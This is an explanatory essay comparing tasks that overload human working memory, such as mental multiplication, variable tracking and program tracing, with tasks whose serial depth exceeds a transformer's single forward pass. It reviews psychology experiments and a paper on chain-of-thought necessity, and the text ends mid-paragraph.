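# Which step-by-step tasks overload human working memory and which exceed a transformer's depth

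## What working memory and a forward pass are, and what makes a task serial

Working memory is the small store in which people hold and change information for a few seconds while they use it. A forward pass is one run of a text through all the layers of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost every current large language model. The two mechanisms have little in common, but each limits what a person or a model can do without writing anything down. The remedy also looks the same, since a person can write intermediate results on paper and a model can produce them as text, called a "chain of thought", before it answers. The term "written steps" covers both.

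Someone multiplying two four-digit numbers in their head can take as long as they like, but has little working memory for the partial products. A transformer that must answer immediately can access the whole problem throughout, but has only a fixed number of layers in which one result can build on another.

### Working memory, span and chunks

The word "working" distinguishes working memory from mere storage. *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* (Hitch, Allen and Baddeley, 2024) reviews the experiments behind Baddeley and Hitch's well-known 1974 account. Healthy adults held irrelevant material in memory while they solved verbal reasoning problems, followed a passage of prose or learned a list. Performance on all three activities suffered little or not at all when the load was well below what the person could remember, and only moderately when it filled the store. Baddeley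 and Hitch inferred that the store is only one part of the system. They added a control component, the "central executive", which directs attention, and they described the verbal store as a loop of inner speech whose contents fade quickly without rehearsal, the silent repetition of those contents.

The usual measure of the store is span, the longest list that a person or model can reproduce correctly in a given test. In a digit span test, the person receives digits one at a time and then repeats them in order. In the backward version, the person repeats them last to first, and so must reverse the digits as well as hold them. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives norms of seven digits forward and five backward. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) reports averages of 6.88 forward and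 5.90 backward for 50 adults tested online. Participants got two sequences at each length, and their score was the greatest length at which they repeated both correctly. The backward average is almost a digit above the norm. Participants saw the digits on a screen, whereas in the classic test someone reads them aloud, and spans from tests that differ in such ways need not agree exactly.

Digits are also easy to remember. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* cites experiments in which people recalled around eight digits but close to six concrete words, and others in which the span was between four and five for colours and between one and two for shaded cubes.

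Seven digits can also take up fewer than seven places in working memory if a person groups them into chunks. Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, defines a chunk as a group of concepts with strong associations to one another and much weaker ones to whatever else the person is holding. The twelve letters "fbicbsibmirs" make only four chunks for someone who notices FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS. To find the limit in chunks, an experimenter has to stop people from forming new groups during the test, for instance by having them repeat a single word so that they cannot rehearse. Across many experiments that met such conditions, Cowan found an average limit of about four chunks. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes a study by Chen and Cowan in which people who could not rehearse recalled only about three chunks, regardless of the length of the list and whether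 each chunk was one word or a well-learned pair.

So seven and four are measurements of different things. The psychologist George Miller, who made the number seven famous in 1956, later recalled that he had seen this by 1954, while writing the lecture behind his article. *George Miller's Magical Number of Immediate Memory in Retrospect* (Cowan, 2015) prints an email in which Miller explains the standard seven as an opening stretch that the person has rehearsed plus a final stretch still echoing in the ear. Psychologists still disagree about what causes the limit. Some hold that items fade with time, others that they interfere with one another, and others that a fixed number of slots, or a divisible resource, runs out. Hitch and colleagues don't take a side between slots and resources, but think it clear that in practice the capacity is a few items.

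Those few places must also hold work in progress. For this reason, Cowan left certain tasks out of his estimates, including the n-back task. In this task, a person compares each new item with the one *n* items earlier and so has to keep updating the set in mind. The results of processing compete with the stored items for room, which in Cowan's view can explain why the task is difficult even when *n* is three.

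The store has no comparable limit on how many operations a person performs one after another. According to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, an item lasts about 15 to 20 seconds if nothing refreshes it, but rehearsal can extend that indefinitely. An operation that replaces its old result with a new one needs no extra room when it is repeated. A farmer counting sheep through a gate holds one number, which takes up about as much memory at 90 as at 20. Counting more sheep takes longer and brings more chances to lose count, which is a real limit but a separate one from the store's capacity.

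### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks, single digits, or short groups of digits. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers reworks those lists in order. In a typical layer, a mechanism called attention first updates each position in the text with information from that position and all earlier ones, giving some more weight than others. The layer then transforms the numbers at each position separately. The next layer does the same to the result, using its own settings, which were fixed by training. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. This whole process is a forward pass, and it produces a single token.

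Wang and colleagues note that a model can attend to any earlier token in its context, the stretch of text it can process at once. In principle, it can access a digit from the top of a long document in the same way as the digit just before, though models sometimes fail to retrieve what is there. Unlike a person holding a list in mind, the model does not have to rehearse the digit to keep it available.

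To produce a second token, the software adds the first to the end of the text and runs the model again. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, work out what this loop allows. Suppose a model with 40 layers forms some useful result in layer 30. Layers 31 to 40 can build on it, both at the same position and, through attention, at every later position. Layers 1 to 29 cannot. Information inside the network moves up the stack or forward along the text, and never back down. The only way from a late layer to an early one leads out of the network: the model produces a token that expresses the result, the token joins the input, and in the next pass layer 1 has it to work with. (Most software saves the numbers from earlier positions and reuses them, which spares a good deal of computation but opens no path downward.)

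Each token the model writes also carries little information. One example model that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyse has 28 layers and passes 2,048 numbers per position from each layer to the next. Its vocabulary has 151,936 tokens, so choosing one conveys at most about 17 bits. A token therefore carries only a small part of what the late layers have computed back to the early layers, and a long intermediate result takes many tokens to write.

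All this holds for the standard transformer, not for neural networks in general. A recurrent network carries its state forward from token to token, so its chain of computation can grow with the length of the text. Some researchers have also proposed feeding a transformer's final numbers back into its first layer without turning them into a token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that either design would let a model run long chains of computation that never appear as text.

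A direct answer is one that a model must give immediately, with no written steps. An answer of one token, such as "yes", takes a single forward pass, and an answer of several tokens takes several. If the number 48213 is two tokens, the model runs twice, and the second pass has the first part of the number in its input. The second pass extends the chain of computation only if the second part of the answer depends on something that the first part expresses. Often it does not, and the two passes then work on separate problems.

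### Memory load and serial depth

Memory load is the number of separate items a person or program must hold in memory at once during a task. A chunk counts as one item. Anything that remains in view on the page does not count.

The serial depth of a computation is the length of its longest chain of dependent steps, where a dependent step is one that cannot start until an earlier step has produced its result. A knockout tournament with eight players takes seven matches in total, but its serial depth is three because matches in the same round can be played at the same time. Adding referees and courts would not reduce the number of rounds, since each round after the first needs the winners of the previous one.

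Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure a neural network similarly. They break its computation into simple operations on one or two numbers each, such as an addition or a multiplication, and look for the longest path from input to output. With one processor for every operation, the length of that path would set the running time. For the largest model in Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, the path through one forward pass has at most 11,322 + 20 × log₂ *T* operations, where *T* is the number of tokens in the text. At the greatest length the model accepts, that comes to 11,662. Each operation is a single piece of arithmetic, and one step of reasoning may take a great many of them, so the figure does not mean that the model can follow a chain of eleven thousand inferences. Making the text a thousand times longer adds only about 200 operations, less than two per cent. A forward pass therefore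 has almost the same depth for a long problem as for a short one, whereas a person can take proportionately more steps on a longer problem.

Serial depth is a property of a method, and a task may have several methods. A round robin could also find the best of the eight players, if each could somehow play all the others at once. The 28 matches would be the first stage, and checking the results for the player who won every match would be the second. This method takes two stages for any number of players, but it requires more matches. A serial task is therefore one for which *every* known efficient method has a serial depth that grows with the size of the input. "Efficient" excludes methods such as looking up the answer in a table of every possible input, which would be impossibly large for all but short inputs.

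Two small cases show that load and depth are separate quantities.

Repeating a list of 30 digits after hearing it once requires a person to remember a lot but work out almost nothing. When the reading stops, the listener must hold all 30 digits. Grouping them in threes leaves ten chunks, more than twice Cowan's average. But the last digit of the answer depends only on the last digit of the list, not on any intermediate result. If each digit is one token, a transformer needs 30 passes to repeat the list, but only because it outputs one token at a time. Each pass has to find the place in the list and copy the next digit.

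Now lay 1,000 coins in a row and ask whether the number of heads is odd. One method is to keep a running answer. Begin with "even", go along the row, switch the answer at every head and leave it alone at every tail. The coins lie in view and a finger can keep the place, so the person holds one item throughout. But each update needs the answer so far, which makes a chain of 1,000 dependent steps. At a coin a second the job takes just under 17 minutes. It is tedious, and a single slip spoils the result, but the thousandth coin demands no more room than the first. A transformer that used this method for a direct answer of one word would have to fit all 1,000 updates into the layers of one forward pass. With written steps it could put down the running answer after every coin, and then each pass would have one update to make. (Other methods for the same question have far shorter chains, so the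 figure of 1,000 describes the running answer and not the question about the coins.)

Doubling the list to 60 digits doubles the load but adds almost no depth, while doubling the row of coins doubles the depth and leaves the load at one. A natural hypothesis is that people without paper fail when the load is high, whatever the depth, and that transformers without written steps fail when the depth is high, whatever the load. Experiment and proof are needed to determine whether this is true, and whether how hard a person finds a task to do mentally indicates how well a model will do on it.

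## Experiments on how many changing items people can keep track of

If people working without paper fail because of load rather than depth, their errors in tracking changing information should increase much more with the number of items than with the number of changes. Psychologists have run experiments on this kind of tracking since 1960, at first with operators of complicated equipment in mind. Most of these experiments varied the number of items, but few also varied the number of changes, so there is less evidence about the effect of changes.

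### The current states of several variables

Yntema and Mueser introduced the standard procedure in 1960. A participant receives a series of messages, each giving the new value of something, and the experimenter occasionally asks for one of the current values. *Memory for Continually Changing Information* (Schoppek, 2000) reports that participants in the study followed either many attributes of one object or the same attribute of many objects, and did worse with many objects. The usual explanation is interference. Someone who follows a single ship's speed, heading and cargo is unlikely to give a speed when asked for the heading, but the speeds of three ships are easy to mix up.

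In 1963 Yntema summarised a series of such experiments as rules for presenting information to an operator. Each variable should have its own exclusive set of possible states, and a few variables with many possible states are better than many variables with few. A computer needs eight bits to record either two variables with 16 states each or eight variables with two states each, but by Yntema's rule a person should do better with the two. This fits the idea that a value takes up one place in working memory however many alternatives it was drawn from. Yntema also found that orderly relations among the present states of different variables could help a great deal, at least in extreme cases, perhaps because they let people store several values as one chunk. Another rule was that a variable should not change more often than necessary, so Yntema evidently thought that updates also make the task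 harder.

Yntema and Mueser changed both the number of objects and the similarity of the values at once. Venturino (1997) separated the two in an experiment that Schoppek reports in detail. A hundred people tracked the changing details of fire engines, such as the number of firefighters on one or the location of another. There were six engines and six attributes, and each attribute had six possible values. Each person tracked two, four and then six values, which came from either one engine or several and from either one attribute or several. People with one engine and one attribute had only one current value to track, so they had to remember its last two, four or six values instead. A block contained 75 to 105 updates, one every seven seconds, and 15 questions at random points.

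Accuracy fell as the number of values rose, and it fell much more steeply when all the values belonged to the same attribute. Similarity accounted for 15 per cent of the variance in performance, while the number of engines accounted for only one per cent. In 44 per cent of the errors, the participant gave the value that had been correct before the latest update. These outdated answers took 4.58 seconds on average, compared with 5.30 seconds for other wrong answers.

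Venturino suspected that people have a smaller capacity for changing information than for static information. Schoppek thought ordinary forgetting was enough to explain Venturino's results, and built a mathematical model to show it. In the model, each update leaves a separate trace in memory, which the person rehearses *n* times. The odds of retrieving a trace *L* seconds later are 2*n*/√*L*. The model fits Venturino's data best with *n* = 12, which gives a retrieval probability of 0.90 after seven seconds and 0.72 after 84. If a person is following *N* variables, the probability that a trace is still current after *k* more updates is (1 − 1/*N*)^*k*. The current value of a variable is therefore two updates old on average when there are two variables and six updates old when there are six, so people following more variables have to rely on older memories.

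Schoppek added interference for values of the same attribute by multiplying the probability of retrieval by 1/*N* + *c*. The best value of *c* was 0.5, which leaves the probability unchanged with two values and reduces it by a quarter with four and a third with six. With only *n* and *c* to adjust, the model accounted for 89 per cent of the variance in Venturino's twelve average scores. A version with interference but no fading over time accounted for 77 per cent.

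In this model, difficulty does not depend on the total number of updates. A question after the hundredth update is no harder than one after the twentieth if the values are equally old. This is an assumption, and Venturino did not set out to compare blocks of different lengths.

A message that a ladder engine now has seven firefighters replaces the old number without using it, so a hundred such updates don't form a chain of a hundred dependent steps. The right answer depends only on the latest message about that engine, and someone who misses one will be wrong only until the next. The same is true of the "keep track" test that psychologists later adapted from Yntema's work. In the version in *Genetic and Environmental Associations Between Processing Speed and Executive Functions*, people see 15 to 25 words from six categories, such as animals and metals, and must remember the latest word in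 each of two to five of those categories. These tasks put a high load on memory and involve many updates, but they have almost no serial depth.

### Tracing a program mentally

In a computer program, by contrast, new values usually depend on old ones. Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan (2021), in *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing*, ran four experiments in which people worked out in their heads what short Python programs would do. They recruited online workers who had passed a short programming test and told them not to use pen and paper.

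The first experiment measured only storage. Fifteen people saw ten pairs such as "x = 4" for two seconds each and then had to give the value of every variable, in random order. They recalled an average of 6.5 values when the variables were letters and 7.2 when they were common nouns, but the difference was not significant. Scores varied widely, and five people averaged nine or more in both conditions.

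In the second experiment, participants saw an eleven-line program one line at a time and could not look back. Each line defined a new variable by adding or subtracting earlier ones, and the trial ended at the first wrong answer. The 14 people whose results counted reached line 7.9 on average. From this, Crichton and colleagues estimate that participants could hold 5.9 variables while calculating. This is not significantly lower than the 6.5 for letters, but with so few people and such large differences between them, a loss of two variables could easily have gone undetected.

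Of the 101 errors, 53 could have come from confusing two variables. If x is 7, t is 6 and b is 13, someone who answers 1 for x − b has probably used t in place of b. The other 48 looked like arithmetic mistakes. The median arithmetic mistake came at about line 3.5, and the median swap at line 7. So people appear to have remembered the values but lost track of which value belonged to which variable. However, swaps are only a narrow majority, and this classification probably exaggerates their increase on later lines, because a wrong number is much more likely to match some swap by coincidence when there are six variables than when there are two.

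Participants made more errors later in the program, but this design cannot separate the effect of memory load from that of the number of steps, because each line adds both a variable to remember and an operation to perform. Crichton and colleagues also never gave a variable a second value, so participants never had to replace an item in memory and could not answer with an outdated value, a common error in Venturino's experiment.

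In the third experiment, the whole program was available, but each line was blurred until the participant moved the cursor over it. Of each program's seven lines, four set a variable to a constant and three combined two earlier variables. In 45 per cent of trials, people started at the top and worked down, as a computer would. In the other 55 per cent, they went to the last line first and then looked up what they needed. Nine of the twelve participants used the same strategy at least 70 per cent of the time.

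Suppose the last line subtracts f from c. Someone who works from the top down calculates c, holds it, calculates f and subtracts. Someone who starts at the bottom must find c, discover that it is a + b, and look up both while remembering that f is still to come. Crichton and colleagues counted returns to a line as signs of forgetting, and people who started at the bottom made 1.37 more returns per line, though some returns may have been checks. When someone works through a chain from its end, every unfinished line is another item to hold, so a deeper chain puts more load on working memory.

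In the fourth experiment, the programs consisted of functions that the 14 participants could open one at a time in any order. Working downwards no longer had an advantage, and both strategies led to about the same number of returns. The steps were not listed from first to last, so participants had to work out the order themselves with either strategy.

### Variables that a person must consider together

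A person tracing a program needs only two of the stored values at a time. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Halford, Baker and colleagues tested how many variables people can handle when they must consider all of them at once. The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who were used to reading the kind of graph in the test. Each problem showed a bar graph of invented data, and participants chose the wording that made a description of it correct.

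The graphs showed statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on others. In a two-way interaction, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and prefer them more strongly for carrot cakes than for chocolate. In a three-way interaction, that difference between carrot and chocolate depends on a third variable, and so on. Each variable had only two values. To keep the amount of reading constant, Halford and colleagues compared one three-way interaction with a pair of two-way interactions that used the same number of bars, and did the same at the next level.

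Accuracy and speed both fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and on five-way interactions the participants did no better than chance. Nothing changed during a problem, so the increase in errors came only from the number of variables. The limit of about four is lower than Crichton's seven pairs, which a person can rehearse and consult separately, and close to Cowan's figure for chunks. In a 2005 University of Queensland statement, Halford warned that an overloaded worker may fall back on a simplified version of a task and so make the wrong decision. Halford's team chose interactions because they can't be split into smaller problems, although many practical problems with more than four variables can.

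### Objects in motion

In *Tracking multiple independent targets*, Pylyshyn and Storm (1988) showed seven students ten crosses, one to five of which flashed to mark them as targets. All ten then moved at random for 7 to 15 seconds while the students kept their eyes on the centre of the screen. The students had to press a key when a target briefly changed into a square. Because the crosses looked identical, the students could recognise a target only by following it continuously after it flashed. Errors increased with the number of targets, but with five the students still responded correctly 85.6 per cent of the time.

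Pylyshyn and Storm wanted to know whether people track the targets simultaneously or attend to them one at a time. Someone attending to them one at a time would memorise each target's position and, on returning to it, assume that the nearest object was the target. This method works if the objects are slow and far apart, so the second experiment used four targets among eight fast, crowded objects. Pylyshyn and Storm applied the method to the actual animations and calculated that, even on generous assumptions about the speed of attention, it would be right at most about 40 per cent of the time. The eleven participants were right on 87 per cent of the trials in which a target flashed.

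The calculation assumes that attention sweeps across the space between targets. If attention can instead jump from one target to the next in about 33 milliseconds, it could still visit them in turn, and the experiment does not rule this out. The limit on how many objects people can track is less disputed. *Design guidelines for animated data visualization based on perceptual capacity limits* puts it at around four, and lower when the display is crowded or fast. Researchers disagree about whether speed impairs tracking directly or whether faster objects just have more close encounters, each of which could lead a viewer to confuse a target with its neighbour. If the encounters are the cause, errors accumulate with each one, much as they would with each step of a discrete task.

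Knowing which objects are targets also differs from knowing which target is which. *Multiple Object Tracking Without Pre-attentive Indexing* describes an experiment in which two, three or four targets were each given a number at the start, and participants had to point out the targets and give their numbers at the end. The objects moved slowly enough for the same people to track the targets without losing any, except perhaps through lapses of attention. Participants still got some numbers wrong when they had tracked the targets correctly, so it seems that a person can keep track of an item but forget its label, as in program tracing.

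All these objects stay in view, which spares the observer much of the work. Balaban and Ullman's *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination* reports nine experiments, with 313 people, that removed this help. According to the Harvard Gazette (2025), participants watched one or two balls bounce around a court and disappear, then had to continue the motion in their heads. Their estimates agreed with where the ball would have gone when there was only one, but their behaviour changed substantially when there were two. Even a second item appears to strain people when they must work out each new position themselves.

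### Long sequences with little to hold

In *Age and Species Comparisons of Visual Mental Manipulation Ability* (2020), Pailian, Carey and colleagues varied both the number of items and the number of updates in one experiment. They hid two, three or four coloured pompoms under cups, swapped pairs of cups up to four times, and asked where a particular colour was. Here the steps do depend on one another, because a swap's effect on a pompom depends on where earlier swaps left it. The 21 adults repeated two digits aloud throughout, which was meant to stop them from rehearsing the colours in words.

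With no swaps, the adults averaged more than 96 per cent accuracy for every number of pompoms. Each additional swap lowered accuracy by a roughly constant amount, which depended largely on the number of pompoms. The drop was much smaller with two pompoms than with three or four, and Pailian and colleagues describe the drop with two as little to none.

This is good evidence that updates take little effort when the load is low, but four swaps is a short chain. Using only two cups also makes the task easier in a way besides reducing the load. Every swap exchanges the same pair, so participants only need to know whether the number of swaps so far is odd or even, as in the coin problem.

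Each swap also takes about three seconds, so people might simply forget while they wait. Pailian and colleagues ruled this out for adults with a computerised version of the task. Their experiments with a Grey parrot called Griffin tested this more directly. Griffin did as well as the adults or better in most conditions, but worse with four pompoms and three or four swaps. The experimenters then gave him only trials with four pompoms and four swaps, and varied how many of the swaps moved the pompom they would ask about. He was right every time if it had not moved, 75 per cent of the time if it had moved once or twice, 33 per cent if it had moved three times, and 58 per cent if it had moved four times. The waiting time was the same in every condition, so it cannot explain the difference, though the experiment had only one bird and twelve trials per condition.

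*Updating, Fast and Slow* helps explain why a second item makes updating harder, using an experiment with almost no other demands. Participants pressed a key to say whether a letter was X or O, and on some trials they also had to store it in place of a letter they were holding in memory. With two items in memory, storing the new letter slowed their responses, as one would expect if they had to work out which item it replaced and attach it to the right place. With one item, they didn't have to work this out, and they responded faster on trials with an update than on trials without one.

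Even easy updates can reduce accuracy as they accumulate. In *Effects of Adult Age on Structural and Operational Capacities in Working Memory* (1991), Salthouse, Babcock and Shaw described eight experiments in which younger and older adults reported the latest value of one of several changing numbers or positions. Accuracy fell as the number of variables or operations increased. The decline was similar in both age groups, though the older adults were less accurate overall.

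Crichton's second experiment gives a rough idea of how often people slip. The participants answered a little over a thousand lines in total and made 48 apparent arithmetic mistakes, or about one in every 22 lines. If slips at that rate were independent, even a person with a perfect memory for the variables would get through 50 lines without one only about a tenth of the time. Careful people would do better than these online workers. But Pailian and colleagues excluded three adults who had been inattentive or looked away, so their results partly leave out the lapses that matter most in a long task.

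The next message about a fire engine corrects such a lapse, but in a dependent chain the error carries forward. If a person working through the row of 1,000 coins makes a wrong update once every thousand coins on average, the chance that the final answer is right is (1 + 0.998^1000)/2, or about 57 per cent, since two slips cancel out. That is barely better than guessing, even though the person never has to hold more than one item in memory. Counting the row a second time hardly helps, because two answers that agree are still wrong more than a third of the time. Writing down the running answer every 50 coins helps much more, because about one stretch in twenty will then contain a slip, and the person can find it by checking that stretch alone.

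## Experiments on mental arithmetic and chains of mental operations

In mental arithmetic, many steps need the results of earlier ones, as in the cup-swapping test, and a person must also hold some of those results in memory until a later step uses them. Multiplying two-digit numbers is a good example because it is short enough to list everything a person must remember at each step.

### What a person holds while multiplying 37 by 48

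Someone who hears "37 times 48" and has nothing to write with can split 37 into 30 and 7, multiply 48 by each, and add the partial products, 1,440 and 336. The table shows what the person still needs after each operation. It counts each number as one item, which understates the memory load of 1,440 unless the person knows it as the number of minutes in a day.

| Operation just finished | Still needed | Items | Digits |
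|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37, 48 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 × 8 = 24 | 37, 48, units digit 4, carry 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 × 4 = 12 | 7, 48, units digit 4, carry 2, 12 | 5 | 7 |
| 12 + 2 = 14, so 30 × 48 = 1,440 | 7, 48, 1,440 | 3 | 7 |
| 7 × 8 = 56 | 7, the 4 of 48, 1,440, units digit 6, carry 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 7 × 4 = 28 | 1,440, units digit 6, carry 5, 28 | 4 | 8 |
| 28 + 5 = 33, so 7 × 48 = 336 | 1,440, 336 | 2 | 7 |
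| 1,440 + 336 = 1,776 | 1,776 | 1 | 4 |

The load peaks just after 7 × 8 = 56, when the person has to multiply 7 by 4 and add the carry while remembering 1,440. The five items held at that point are slightly more than Cowan's average of about four, and the person must also remember their place in the procedure, which the table leaves out. If the problem stays in view, the peak is four items and comes one operation later.

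The method takes seven operations, but its serial depth is three if the final addition counts as one step. Getting 33 requires the carry from 56, and the final sum requires 33. The four multiplications are independent, so four people could do them simultaneously, but one person has to do them one at a time and store the results.

Another way to compute 37 × 48 has a longer chain of steps but a smaller memory load. Because 48 is 3 × 16, a person can multiply 37 by 3 to get 111, then double it four times to get 222, 444, 888 and finally 1,776. This takes five dependent steps, but the person holds only the current number and how many doublings remain. Most people would probably find this method easier once they had noticed it.

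### Forgotten numbers and forgotten carries

Hitch (1978) had people add multi-digit numbers that they had heard. They worked through each problem in stages and tended to forget the original numbers and interim results that they did not use immediately, which accounted for some of their errors. They did better with a written record of the problem. Furst and Hitch (2000), in *Separate roles for executive and phonological components of working memory*, attribute this to the lower load on temporary storage.

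Furst and Hitch tried to separate remembering the problem from calculating the answer. Thirty students added pairs of three-digit numbers, which either disappeared after four seconds or stayed on the screen. In some trials the students repeated the word "the" once a second, which prevents rehearsal. Repeating the word doubled the proportion of wrong answers from 16 to 32 per cent when the numbers disappeared, but made no difference when they stayed on the screen. The students apparently needed inner speech to remember the numbers but not to add them.

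In the next experiment, the numbers always stayed in view, but 24 students had a harder distraction, which was to alternate between the alphabet and the days of the week ("D, Friday, E, Saturday" and so on) in time with a metronome. The distraction raised error rates almost only on problems with carries. Errors rose from 0 to 1 per cent on problems with no carries, from 2 to 30 per cent with one carry, and from 12 to 45 per cent with two. About half of all errors were forgotten carries, as in 245 + 162 = 307, and only a tenth were unnecessary carries.

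The students also recited less accurately when the addition had more carries. Problems with carries take longer, so the recitation might have got worse with time. Furst and Hitch tested this by having another group recite without doing arithmetic. Their error rate was between 10 and 14 per cent whether they recited for 15 seconds or for a minute.

A carry in these problems is always 1, so the students were forgetting very little information. Furst and Hitch think carrying is hard because a person has to suppress the strong habit of going straight on to the next column, not because memory has run out of room. They also consider the possibility that people set a mental flag for each carry and can track only a limited number at once. That would be a capacity limit, and the experiments do not rule it out. A carry also makes one column depend on another, so problems with more carries can have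 a longer chain of steps as well as more to remember, and this design cannot separate the two effects.

DeStefano and LeFevre (2004), in *The role of working memory in mental arithmetic*, reviewed research on problems ranging from 3 + 4 to 345 + 29. How much each part of working memory contributes depends on the complexity of the problem, how it is presented and the person's mathematical skill. Performance can be only loosely connected to digit span. One patient could repeat only three digits but had no unusual difficulty with spoken problems such as 173 + 68, which contains five.

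The best evidence on multiplication comes from *Memory Updating and Mental Arithmetic* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2016). In the first experiment, 47 people, mostly students, solved four types of multiplication problem with no time limit. They got 92 per cent right when multiplying a two-digit number by a single digit, 86 per cent with a three-digit number and 73 per cent with a four-digit number. When both numbers had two digits, as in 37 × 48, they got 60 per cent right.

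Han counts at least two, three, four and five steps in these problems. If every step were equally likely to go wrong, the two-step result would imply about 84 per cent accuracy for four steps and 81 per cent for five. Actual scores were much lower, so steps in longer problems seem more error-prone, as expected if people must hold more in memory while doing them. The comparison is rough because longer problems also involve more carries, which Han's count leaves out.

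The participants also took three memory tests. In one, they saw a digit in each of three to five boxes, and then instructions such as "+1" or "−4" appeared in one box at a time. They had to keep the current value of every box in mind. Scores on this test correlated with accuracy in multiplication (0.62). Scores on the other two tests, which involved remembering letters between sentences and the positions of dots, did not correlate significantly with multiplication accuracy. But the test with boxes also involves arithmetic, so people who are good at arithmetic would do well on both it and multiplication.

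A second experiment, with 53 people, therefore included a version without numbers. Each box contained a dot at one edge, and participants mentally moved it a quarter-turn in the direction shown by an arrow. Scores on this test also predicted accuracy on the harder multiplication problems (a correlation of 0.42), though not significantly on the easier ones. In two other tests, each new item replaced the old one. Neither correlated significantly with multiplication, but one had a correlation of 0.40 with the harder problems, almost the same as the dot test. The experiment therefore does not establish that multiplication depends specifically on the ability to calculate a new value from an old one.

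### Chains with one number to hold

A person adding a column of figures only has to remember the running total. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of Working Memory, Strategy Use, and Single-Step Mental Addition*, timed Chinese primary school pupils on sums of this kind, which they had to add from left to right. The same total could take two steps or four. The order of the numbers also determined whether the intermediate totals were round. For example, the first total is 20 in 7 + 13 + 9 but 16 in 7 + 9 + 13.

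With round totals, two steps took 3.5 seconds on average and four took 5.3. Without round totals, the times were 6.5 and 9.0 seconds. Each additional step added about a second, but four easy steps took less time than two hard ones, so for these pupils the difficulty of the steps mattered at least as much as their number.

Replacing one total with the next does not immediately remove the old one from memory. According to *Activation of the intermediate sum in intentional and automatic calculations*, people who have just added three numbers have difficulty distinguishing the sum of the first two from the numbers in the problem. This resembles the outdated answers in Venturino's experiment. So even when a person needs only the running total, other numbers may still compete for their attention.

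People can also choose the order in which they add numbers. *Decade effects in mental addition* analyses the ways in which someone can add two more numbers to a running total. With a total of 27 and the numbers 6 and 4 to come, they can add 6 first to reach 33, add 4 first to reach 31, or add 6 and 4 together and then add 10 to the total. Adding the new numbers together first takes the same number of additions, but one of them no longer depends on the running total. Someone with eight numbers could add them in pairs, then keep adding the subtotals in pairs until one total remained, which would cut the longest chain from seven additions to three. This would not help a person working alone, who would still have to do all seven additions one at a time and would have to hold up to three subtotals instead of one.

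In *The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations*, Sackur and Dehaene (2009) studied chains of two operations, about the shortest possible. Participants saw a digit, added or subtracted two, and then decided whether the result was more or less than five. In four experiments, they found that people performed the operations roughly in order, but that the comparison seemed to begin before the addition or subtraction had finished. At first, it used the digit on the screen instead of the result. For example, if the digit is 4 and the instruction is to add two, the correct answer is "more", but comparing the original digit with five gives "less".

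They also found that participants could perform each operation on a digit they did not consciously see, but could not then chain the two together. Passing a result from one operation to the next seems to need conscious control, even when there is only one digit to remember. Other experimenters have found that people respond more slowly when the second of two tasks needs the result of the first than when the tasks are unrelated.

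The idea that people can take as many steps as they like needs qualifying, because chaining operations is slow and takes effort, and someone in a hurry may use the wrong input. Still, a person who has finished one addition can begin another, and nothing in these experiments suggests a fixed maximum number of steps.

### Facts that lead to other facts

A result retrieved from long-term memory can be a fact instead of a number. In 1969 Collins and Quillian timed people as they judged whether short sentences such as "A canary is a bird" were true. Quillian had written a computer program that stored facts in a hierarchy, with "canary" below "bird", "bird" below "animal", and each property at the highest level to which it applied. The program stored the property of having skin with "animal", so it could work out that a canary has skin by going up two levels.

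If human memory has the same structure, people should take longer to judge a sentence that spans more levels, and they did. They took between about 1 and 1.5 seconds to respond, and each additional level added roughly 75 milliseconds. Taken at face value, this means a person can move from one familiar fact to the next in less than a tenth of a second.

Later experiments cast doubt on this interpretation. People can name an example of a bird as quickly as an example of an animal, which suggests that they can reach either category directly. They also confirm that a dog is an animal faster than that it is a mammal, although "mammal" is the closer category. Familiarity and association strength evidently affect the times, and many people have probably stored "a canary is an animal" as a separate fact. The 75 milliseconds may therefore not be the time taken by one hop, meaning a retrieval that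 uses the result of the previous retrieval.

Retrieving an item from long-term memory puts little strain on working memory. Hitch and colleagues describe an experiment in which people recalled items from long-term memory and counted backwards for 20 seconds between one item and the next. The counting should have emptied the short-term store, but it did not affect recall. In the experiments by Furst and Hitch, adding digits without carrying also relied mostly on retrieving known facts, and reciting letters and days hardly disturbed it.

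This may explain why "the mother of the singer of this song" feels like one question, even though answering it takes two retrievals. If the song is "Imagine", a person who knows the facts thinks of John Lennon and then of his mother, Julia. Once they have his name, they can forget the song and need only remember that they are looking for his mother. Both facts come to mind quickly, and the person doesn't have to hold a partial result in mind while doing something else.

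Naming the mother of a song's singer takes two dependent steps, even if the question seems easy to a person. They must identify the singer before they can recall the mother, unless they have learned the connection between the song and the mother directly. People notice the separate steps when one of them fails, for example when they recognise the voice but cannot think of the name. A transformer that must answer without writing out intermediate steps has to complete both within its layers.

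A longer question can also raise the load. To find "the birthplace of the mother of the singer of this song", a person has to identify the singer first, although the question mentions the singer last. If they have only heard the question, they must remember "mother" and "birthplace" until they can use them. This is similar to tracing a program from its last line. If the question is written down, they can reread it and again need to hold only about one item in memory.

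### Paper, tokens and practice

Writing on paper reduces the number of items a person must hold in working memory. For 37 × 48, writing down the problem lowers the peak from five items to four, and writing down the partial product 1,440 as well lowers it to three. Someone who also writes every digit and carry, as schools teach, has to hold little more than the product they have just retrieved. The calculation still takes seven operations, with a chain of three dependent steps.

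Movable objects can have a similar effect. In *Interactivity mitigates the impact of working memory depletion on mental arithmetic performance* (Vallée-Tourangeau, Sirota and Vallée-Tourangeau, 2016), 52 students added eleven single digits. In one condition, the digits were printed on a sheet and the students had to keep their hands flat on the table. In the other, the digits were on wooden tokens they could move. The students did some of the sums while repeating the word "the".

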